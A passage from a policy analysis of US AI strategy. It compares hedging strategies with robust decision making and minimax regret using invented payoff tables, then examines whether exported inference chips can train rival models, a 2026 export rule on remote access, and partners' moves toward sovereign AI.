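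The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, in exchange for publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. A schedule also puts pressure on testers to pass a model that developers are expecting. Committing to evaluation dates without promising that models will pass would reduce that pressure.

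Developers can choose how far an open model trails their own best system, but they cannot control how far open models in general trail the best closed ones. White House official Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Chinese open models would fall further behind if American companies protected their closed models better. The Chinese government has its own reasons for favouring open models, but it could also tell its companies to stop releasing them. In either case, an American model that would have added nothing new might become the most dangerous open model available, so testers would have to repeat the comparison before every release.

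## How to compare strategies without trusting one forecast

Each of the four hedges does well in some futures and badly in others, so officials choosing among them have to weigh one future against another. The standard method is to multiply a strategy's payoff in each possible future by the probability of that future, add up the results, and pick the strategy with the highest total, or expected value. This works for an insurer with decades of accident records, but less well for AI, because forecasters' dates for AGI differ by decades and the people who must agree on a policy may not agree on the probabilities.

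RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, defines "deep uncertainty" as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. AI policy meets all three conditions. Officials disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development, how likely a fast takeoff is, and how many foreign sales to give up for a longer lead over China.

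### Robust decision making

The RAND authors propose a method called robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were separately working on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Bankes, a computer scientist, was working on how imperfect computer models could inform policy decisions, especially in preparing for future wars. Analysts who use the method repeat four steps:

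1. They list the possible strategies and the uncertain facts that could make each one succeed or fail.
2. They calculate how each strategy performs in a large number of different futures. In his slides, Lempert describes running a model thousands to millions of times.
3. They pick a strategy that performs reasonably well in most futures, then use the computer to search for futures in which it fails.
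4. They revise the strategy to deal with those failures, or add a new one to the list, and test again.

An analyst can use a computer model to test a policy against many possible futures without predicting which one will happen. The analyst wants those futures to be as varied as the known facts allow, whereas an engineer simulating an aircraft wants the one model that matches the real aircraft. The analyst would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because an implausible future can be removed later if it affects the result.

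The 2003 book demonstrates the method on sustainable development. The team rejected several strategies before it found one that did well. Under that strategy, governments set ten-year environmental milestones and adjust their policies every year to reach them, provided the cost stays within limits. It performed well under four sets of values. A group standing in for the public then invented surprises, and the team tested the strategy against those too. It still failed in a few futures, and the authors called the decision not to guard against them a wager. They offered the exercise as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

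This strategy succeeded because it could change. The paper finds that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they include rules for responding to new information. An adaptive plan needs "signposts", which are observations that indicate when officials should change course.

### Uses in AI policy

AI researchers have adopted the reasoning behind robust decision making more than its computational methods. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the approach for AI safety and describes two ways plans built on contested forecasts go wrong. The parties may disagree about the assumptions and do nothing, or they may adopt a plan that fails when events differ from what they expected.

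*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies under different timelines and different levels of difficulty in alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. None of the three does best in every case. Cooperative development does best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. A national bid for strategic advantage becomes more attractive when timelines are shorter or alignment is moderately hard, especially if other countries are unlikely to cooperate. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short.

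According to *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, most AI scenarios so far are "much more illustrative than comprehensive". That is also true of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. The 2003 RAND book warns that any small set of scenarios is partly arbitrary, and that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories about slow, cumulative change. A sudden takeoff makes a better story than twenty years of gradual adoption, so planners may give it more attention than the evidence justifies.

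In a 2026 RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues apply this reasoning without a computer model. They separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise in government, from policies that depend on a particular one. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment makes sense only if it is not.

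A common argument is that governments should plan for short timelines because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. This has some merit, since evaluation staff and monitoring systems would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. But regulation that comes too early can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any spending.

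### Regret and expected value

Minimax regret is a way to choose without probabilities. A strategy's regret in a given world is the gap between its payoff there and the payoff of the best strategy for that world:

regret = best payoff available in that world − payoff of the chosen strategy

An official works out each strategy's regret in every world, notes the largest, and chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

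The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and later in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). In the book he calls the gap "loss", because he thought "regret" was too emotional and likely to suggest that people always find out what they missed. He believed people should normally act on their own probabilities, but recognised that these are often vague. People who follow the minimax rule can at least say how much they could lose by their choice, and no forecast changes that figure. Savage considered the rule acceptable when the figure is small compared with what the alternatives could lose.

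Minimising regret, unlike planning for the worst outcome, allows evidence to change a decision. In Savage's example, a man wonders whether his ladder is safe. He loses 1 point if he replaces it. If he uses it, he gains 1 point if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A man who considers only the worst outcome replaces the ladder whatever tests show, because some chance of injury always remains. Minimising regret also counts the 2-point difference between using a sound ladder and replacing it, so a good test can change his mind. A government that planned only for the worst AI scenario would likewise ignore any evidence that takeoff was slow.

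The RAND researchers adapted Savage's rule by looking for strategies with small regret across many futures and several sets of values, without requiring the smallest possible maximum regret.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented. A payoff measures, in arbitrary points, how well a strategy serves the country. Under the hedge, the country keeps frontier compute at home and sells inference abroad through American clouds.

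| Strategy | Payoff in a fast takeoff | Payoff in a slow takeoff | Regret in a fast takeoff | Regret in a slow takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 90 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Adoption-first | 20 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hedge | 75 | 75 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The hedge is not the best strategy in either world, but it has by far the smallest maximum regret. To compare expected values, let p be the chance of a fast takeoff:

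- Frontier-first: 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p
- Adoption-first: 20p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 70p
- Hedge: 75p + 75(1 − p) = 75

The hedge has the highest expected payoff when p is between about 21 and 70 per cent. It beats adoption-first when 75 > 90 − 70p, which means p > 15/70, and it beats frontier-first when 75 > 40 + 50p, which means p < 35/50.

The RAND book recommends that analysts ask how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. Here, an official who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 25 per cent and one who puts it at 65 per cent should choose the same policy, so they don't need to agree on the forecast.

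Even people further apart might compromise. Savage proposed a version of his rule for groups that share the same aims but disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates how much they would sacrifice under each option, and the group picks the option whose largest sacrifice is smallest. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 90 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The first expects 85 points from frontier-first, the second expects 83 from adoption-first, and both expect 75 from the hedge. Of these three, the rule picks the hedge, under which the first adviser gives up 10 points and the second gives up 8. Under frontier-first the second adviser would expect to lose 38 points, and under adoption-first the first would expect to lose 58.

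Savage called his group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion held by one member counts as much as an opinion held by all the others. Members could also lie about their probabilities to sway the decision toward the option they prefer.

### When the hedge fails

The hedge scores 75 in both a fast and a slow takeoff only if two assumptions hold. The first is that foreign buyers cannot use compute exported for inference to train models. If they can, a fast takeoff might produce rivals running on American chips, and the hedge's score in that scenario falls to 50. The second is that partners keep buying American services even though Washington could cut them off. If they leave, the score in a slow takeoff falls to 55.

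| Condition of the hedge | Payoff in a fast takeoff | Payoff in a slow takeoff | Chance of fast takeoff at which it has the highest expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 75 | 75 | 21 to 70 per cent | 15 |
| Exported compute can train models | 50 | 75 | 33 to 47 per cent | 40 |
| Partners leave | 75 | 55 | 39 to 50 per cent | 35 |
| Both failures occur | 50 | 55 | None | 40 |

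After either failure alone, the hedge is best only within a narrow range of takeoff forecasts, so the forecast starts to matter. An official who puts the chance at 60 per cent would choose the hedge while it works but should switch to frontier-first after either failure.

When both failures occur, no forecast can rescue the hedge on expected value. Frontier-first and adoption-first tie when the chance of a fast takeoff is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Each is then worth about 61 points, which is the least that the better of the two is ever worth. If the hedge cannot win there, it cannot win anywhere. Writing a for its payoff in a fast takeoff and b for its payoff in a slow one, it has to satisfy

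5a + 7b > 730

The working hedge scores 900 on this test. It scores 775 if exported compute can train models, 760 if partners leave, and 635 if both happen.

The hedge is still the best choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 40, compared with 50 for frontier-first and 70 for adoption-first. Two officials could therefore accept every number in the table and choose different policies, with one rejecting the hedge because it never has the highest expected value and the other choosing it because it limits the largest regret.

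Savage's own condition for using the rule favours the first official, because a maximum regret of 15 is small beside 50 and 70, but the broken hedge's 40 is not small beside 50. His full theory also allows random choices. A government that chose frontier-first with a probability of 7/12 and adoption-first otherwise would have an expected regret of about 29 in either world, well below 40. No government should choose its national strategy at random, and once the choice was made it would still face a possible regret of 50 or 70, but the calculation shows how poor the broken hedge has become.

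In this example, evidence about exported compute and partners' behaviour is more useful than a better takeoff forecast. If the assumptions about both hold, any takeoff estimate between 21 and 70 per cent leads to the same choice. If both assumptions fail, no estimate makes the hedge best on expected value, and only an official whose priority is to limit the largest regret would keep it.

### Paying to keep a choice open

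The table treats strategy as a single decision, but a government can learn and change course. Real options analysis puts a value on that flexibility. The RAND book describes how companies used tools for pricing financial options to value the ability to expand or stop factory and research projects after learning more.

A second example with invented numbers applies the idea to open weights. Publishing a model now yields 10 points in sales, influence and goodwill. Holding it back gives up those points but lets its developer or the government withdraw it later. Let q be the chance that the model turns out to be dangerous, and r the chance that officials notice in time. If both happen, withdrawal avoids a loss of 60. Holding back pays when

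60 × q × r > 10, or q × r > 1/6

If officials would certainly notice the danger, holding back is the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds about 17 per cent. If they would notice only half the time, the chance has to exceed about 33 per cent. If they would notice less than one time in six, holding back is never the better choice, even when the danger is certain, because they would too rarely use the power to withdraw the model.

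Governments can raise r by testing models, requiring companies to report problems, and hiring people who understand the results. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), advises governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while improving their information and legal powers, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Bullock (2026) stresses that these tools should also work for developments nobody has foreseen. In the example, if the chance of danger is 25 per cent, raising the chance of noticing it from 50 to 80 per cent increases the value of holding back from 7.5 to 12 points, which is enough to change the decision.

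Holding a model back need not be permanent. Suppose the developer can still earn 6 points by publishing later if no danger appears. With a 25 per cent chance of danger and a 50 per cent chance of noticing it, waiting is now worth

60 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 6 = 12

which beats the 10 points from publishing immediately. But if users have adopted a Chinese model by then and late publication earns only 3 points, waiting is worth 9.75, and the developer should publish now.

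Options can also lose value when others copy the technology. Suppose another country publishes a similar model that would cause 40 of the 60 points of harm anyway. Withholding the American model then avoids only 20 points, and q × r has to exceed one half.

Officials also need to know which evidence should prompt them to use an option. Sarma and colleagues would have security measures respond as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before a company sells it. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, although governments would have to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and experts dispute what each milestone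 means.

The authors concede that on the shortest timelines, officials may have to decide before the evidence arrives. In the example, this makes r small, so being able to wait has little value unless monitoring is already in place.

### Limits of the calculations

The payoffs are judgements, and their scale matters as much as their order. If a fast takeoff matters ten times as much as a slow one, the payoffs in that world become 900, 200 and 750. The working hedge then has a regret of 150 in a fast takeoff, while frontier-first still has a maximum regret of 50, so frontier-first is the better choice under minimax regret. The hedge has the highest expected value only if the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 3 and 19 per cent.

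As an alternative, the RAND book offers relative regret, which divides the regret by the best payoff available in the same world. The idea is that missing $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. By this measure the hedge falls 17 per cent short of the best payoff in both worlds and frontier-first falls 56 per cent short in the slow one, so the hedge wins again. But dividing removes the extra weight on the fast world, which is a mistake if that world does matter ten times as much.

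The choice under minimax regret can also change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. If officials return to the original numbers and add a crash programme that scores 140 in a fast takeoff and zero in a slow one, the best possible result in a fast takeoff rises to 140. This raises the hedge's largest regret to 65 and leaves frontier-first's at 50. The crash programme has a maximum regret of 90, so officials reject it, but adding it has moved them from the hedge to frontier-first. Savage, who credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff, compares this to a customer who changes his order from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher has geese. He answered that minimax regret is a practical rule of thumb and does not identify the best act.

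Neither method captures how rivals react if analysts treat the worlds as fixed. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost immediately. An American crash programme might therefore start the race it was meant to win. A strategy can even score higher because it makes its favoured scenario more likely. If frontier-first raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 40 to 60 per cent, its expected value would rise from 60 to 70, although a faster takeoff might leave everyone less safe. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, an observation about progress in computer chips that companies helped make true by adopting it as a target.

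Robustness does not suit every decision-maker. The RAND paper acknowledges that a leader who regards missing a rare opportunity as failure may care more about the few futures with huge gains than about avoiding losses in the rest. Some advocates of a frontier-first strategy see superintelligence as such an opportunity.

Flexibility can also be a weakness. The authors warn that officials sometimes use adaptive plans as an excuse to postpone hard choices. They also cite Thomas Schelling's game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly cannot swerve has the advantage. In cloud sales, a binding promise never to cut a partner off might keep more customers than reserving the right to do so.

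Half-measures also do badly when success requires a minimum scale. If a leading training run needs about five gigawatts of power by 2030, as an estimate cited by Egan suggests, a country with six gigawatts could not give half to foreign customers and still have enough for one.

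## Can exported inference compute be used for training?

In the invented example above, the hedge lost a third of its value in a fast takeoff when foreign buyers could train models on chips exported for inference. Exporters can't rely on the distinction between inference and training, because most advanced chips can do both, developers now use inference to train models, and a customer can buy a model's answers and train another model on them.

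### Chips that do both jobs

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Inference runs the calculation forwards to produce an answer. Training also runs it backwards to find how much each of the model's weights contributed to an error, then adjusts the weights. The backward step needs more memory and more communication between chips, but it doesn't need a different kind of chip, so an operator can convert a server from inference to training by loading different software.

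Some chips suit inference better than training. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. By Nvidia's specifications, it has about a seventh of the peak speed of the older H100 but reads its memory faster. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 is good at answering requests but poor at training large models from scratch. Washington could export only chips like the H20, but the Emirati partnership covers Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American companies also use for training.

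### How much training a cluster could do

The computing available for a training run is a simple product:

chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds = total training compute

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. With 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the total is

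100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁶

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Egan cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶. The cluster could perform more operations than either estimate, though only slightly more than the second. Qatar's national company may import 100,000 chips through 2028, and G42 would reportedly buy that many each year. If either company bought Blackwell chips and linked them all, it would have enough computing power to train a model on the scale of Grok 4.

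Smaller clusters take much longer to reach Epoch's figure:

| Chips | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 66 days |
| 50,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 132 days |
| 20,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 months |
| 1,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 18 years |

Grok 4 no longer represents the frontier. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every five and a half months, the rate Egan cites, they would have reached about 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. The 100,000-chip cluster would need about 19 months to do that much. But better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement halves every eight months, Egan's other rate, then by the same date about 17,000 chips could match Grok 4's capability in 90 days. These rough extrapolations from past trends suggest that a large exported cluster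 is enough to reproduce a recent model but too small to overtake the leaders with compute alone.

### Inference that feeds training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and for problems that take long chains of reasoning, it can use more compute than adjusting the weights.

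The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning varies widely between developers. When xAI launched Grok 4, its presentation suggested it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model put the compute budget for everything after pretraining at more than 10 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. Both figures come from the developers, and neither shows how much compute went into generating attempts.

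This work is also easier to spread across distant sites. Suppose a developer updates a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and sends the new version to a remote site over a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The remote site can then generate attempts for hours and send back text, which takes up far less space. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way, with contributors in different places generating the attempts. INTELLECT-2 shows that exported inference servers can contribute to training without being part of one large, tightly connected cluster. But it was small and started from an existing open model, so it doesn't prove that the arrangement works at the frontier.

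Developers also use inference to generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions and code, which they filter and use to train the next model. In a takeoff, the most valuable use of inference might be automated research, in which copies of a model design experiments and write the software to run them. A foreign laboratory could do all of this with an open-weight model on its own chips, and most of its servers would be running inference.

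### Distillation through purchased access

Distillation does not require exported chips. Serving inference from the United States protects a model's weights, but customers can still buy its outputs and train their own models on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. By its count, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long, the campaigns collected about 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. Those tokens would equal about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained its V3 model. They could still be valuable, because a few examples of good reasoning can teach a model more than many ordinary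 web pages.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its attribution. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain much of that company's progress. The campaigns are good evidence that rivals try to distil American models and that account checks don't stop them at first, but weaker evidence that distillation closes the gap with those models.

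A distiller also depends on continued access to a better model. If the US government or the model's developer withholds the newest one, the distiller can copy only the previous generation. In a fast takeoff, that might leave it far behind, so withholding models protects against distillation in a way that chip controls do not.

### What slows conversion

A data centre built for inference may be poorly suited to training. In pretraining, thousands of chips must exchange results every few seconds, and a slow network leaves most of them idle. If a weak network cut utilisation from 35 per cent to 10 per cent, the 100,000-chip cluster would produce about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, less than half of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. An owner could install a better network, but that would take months and require more equipment, which exporters might notice.

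Having compute spread across many sites is less of an obstacle to training than it used to be. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated network so that they could share training work. Epoch AI calculated that year that developers could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected them to build larger single sites first. OpenAI and Microsoft planned their networks for training across sites. A government that owned ten inference sites with ordinary connections could use them fairly easily for reinforcement learning, but would find it much harder to pretrain a large model on them.

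Customer contracts also limit how many chips are free for training. If three quarters of a 100,000-chip cluster served banks and ministries, the remaining 25,000 chips would need about nine months to match Grok 4's training compute. The owner could go faster by cutting off its customers, or it could use chips that are idle at night to generate synthetic data.

Running a very large training job also takes experience. When Meta's engineers trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, they reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A team without software to detect failures and resume quickly would waste much of its cluster's computing time. A rich government can hire people with this experience, and published methods shorten the learning period, so inexperience causes less delay as the years pass.

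### Safeguards and their blind spots

Washington and its companies have five main ways to keep exported compute from training rivals.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | A host secretly reassigning servers to its own training run | Customers who train on capacity they rent, and a host that seizes the site |
| Workload monitoring | Pretraining, which keeps many chips busy and communicating for weeks | Synthetic data, automated research and the inference half of reinforcement learning |
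| Customer checks | Rentals to known Chinese companies and their subsidiaries | Front companies, and approved partners who train models of their own |
| Caps on chips | Training runs that need more chips than the cap allows | Several buyers pooling their chips, better algorithms and distillation |
| Remote shut-off | Further use after officials discover a breach | Models already trained, and chips that have no such feature |

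Workload monitoring has the most serious gap because developers increasingly train models with workloads that look like inference. An operator could look for signs of reinforcement learning, such as frequent deliveries of new model weights, but a company that often updates its chatbot would produce similar records. Stricter monitoring would require reading customers' work, which conflicts with the privacy American officials have promised foreign buyers.

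Government records could help detect training on exported chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would reveal a large undeclared cluster, but not what its owner was computing.

Export caps work only if officials base them on what a buyer could train. In January 2026 BIS published conditions in the Federal Register for selling some advanced chips to China. One limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers. This preserves an American advantage in numbers, but if American customers bought a million chips of one type, Chinese customers could still buy 500,000, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Another condition requires buyers to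 screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as sales to China fell. In October 2023, BIS had barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether this covered renting out computing power.

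The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a restricted company a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

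The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. A Blackwell chip at the speed used above has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the limit. In 90 days they could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and they would need 60 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The limit still leaves room for substantial training, however. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. A company with 750 such chips, about enough to reach the limit, could repeat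 that run in about five months.

#### How the rule treats training

The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for restricted companies to train advanced models, but its test applies equally to inference. BIS says it is limiting computing power at a level suitable for "training or running of advanced SI models", where SI is the administration's term for AI. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions therefore needs the same licence as one that trains a model on them. This is sensible, because the data centre's operator would struggle to tell the two apart and the customer could switch between them overnight.

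Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, even if the customers are from elsewhere. So a Singaporean start-up couldn't avoid the rule by renting the chips, training a model and handing it to a Chinese client. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, according to WilmerHale.

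BIS adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This takes account of recent progress in training across distant sites, but it may miss a Chinese company that rents 290 Blackwell chips from each of 35 unconnected operators, about 10,000 in total, and uses its own software to collect the attempts the chips generate for reinforcement learning. The definition includes digital links, but BIS may have to decide whether a customer's own software links separate data centres.

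#### Countries and exemptions

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. This requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. Officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

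Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. This favours American cloud companies over local ones, much as the Framework for AI Diffusion did. But WilmerHale points out that the worldwide control on remote access has no exception for American operators. An American company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence but needs one to rent large amounts of their computing power to Alibaba.

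The exemption for recommender systems applies only if a restricted company uses the computing power for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so a shopping site's chatbot would not qualify. Outsiders would find it hard to verify whether customers respect the limit, since the same chips could run either system.

Existing data centres that serve restricted companies above the threshold must have a licence by 17 February 2027. Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

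#### Early objections

Much of the early legal criticism concerns how BIS treats past deployments. BIS maintains that its 2023 restriction already covered some remote access, including cases in which a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". National Law Review adds that in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce limits on AI models that would have restricted remote access services. Companies that followed the law as they understood it could now face penalties, which would make foreign operators warier of American hardware and would not undo any training that has already happened.

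WilmerHale, which also questions BIS's legal authority, considers the threshold low. It notes that the Framework's licence exemption for small orders would have allowed more than twice as much computing power. That exemption covered up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because the Framework counted the chips a buyer received, while the new rule counts the computing power a restricted company can use.

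Some allies will face problems that have little to do with remote access. Holland & Knight warns that new conditions on chip factories will immediately disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips unless they already have approval. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change these provisions.

The remote-access control's larger limitation is that it applies only to companies from a list of restricted countries. It doesn't stop an Emirati or Qatari company from training a frontier model for itself, and it doesn't mention distillation. The rule also removed the Framework's control on model weights. Licences for particular deals could limit a partner's own training, but officials would have to write the limit into each one.

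### How much of the hedge survives

In a slow takeoff, the hedge keeps nearly all of its value even if partners can train models on exported inference chips. A partner that converted 20,000 of these chips would need most of a year to match the compute used to train Grok 4, and could usually buy access to a better model. Distillation would cost American developers some sales, but BIS would have years to refine thresholds and close gaps. Refusing to export inference compute because a partner might train a model on it would give up a large market to avoid a modest loss.

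Ownership would be decisive in a fast takeoff, because the US government could still redirect chips that American companies run abroad but would lose those that partners own and run. A partner with 100,000 chips could begin reinforcement learning or automated research immediately if it had a strong model, such as an open-weight one. Training a model from scratch would take 66 days of computing, and rebuilding networks and assembling a team could add months, while the takeoff might last only six months. The hedge is therefore weakest against a partner that prepared in advance.

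Whether a partner can use exported chips for training depends more on the size of its clusters than on the word "inference" in the contract. A government with 1,000 chips can run sensitive public services but will not catch up with the frontier by pretraining. One with 10,000 could reproduce older models and do useful reinforcement learning. Officials licensing 100,000 chips should assume that they are exporting a training cluster and attach conditions on training to the licence before the chips leave. Qatar's national company can import that many by the end of 2028, so officials should write its conditions before the first large shipment.

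## Do partners turn to sovereign AI when dependence is used against them?

In the invented example of the hedge, the payoff in a slow takeoff fell from 75 points to 55 if partners stopped buying American services. A country can use its partners' dependence as leverage only while they stay, and doing so gives them a reason to leave. Their usual alternative is sovereign AI, in which a state itself controls some layer of AI, such as data centres, models, data or operation.

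The figures from the cloud example show how one cut-off could weaken American leverage. That partner would lose $3 billion without a backup and $600 million with one. Suppose the backup costs $300 million, and let p be the partner's estimate of the chance of a cut-off. The partner should buy the backup when

p × ($3 billion − $600 million) > $300 million, or p > 12.5 per cent

A partner that sees a 5 per cent chance of a shutdown does not build a backup, and Washington can demand concessions worth up to $150 million. If a shutdown raises that estimate to 20 per cent, the partner builds one. Washington can demand up to $600 million until the backup is ready, but only $120 million afterwards, which is less than before the shutdown even though the threat is now more believable.

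### What followed the June 2026 shutdown

European politicians reacted within a day of the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026), an Armenian version of a Euronews round-up, quotes French, British and Dutch politicians who wanted more investment at home. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back and also called for Dutch models.

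At a G7 summit lunch in Évian on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned, in front of President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, that if the United States could cut off access to its AI "from one day to the next", it would harm both European economies and the American companies. His warning was reported by TechCrunch in an article reposted on poweredbyai.app as *World leaders want American AI* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns. Macron was asking for dependable access, and *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for countries outside the United States.

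Competitors responded just as quickly. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser add that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging customers to use open-weight models. These campaigns show that sellers expected demand, but not whether anyone bought.

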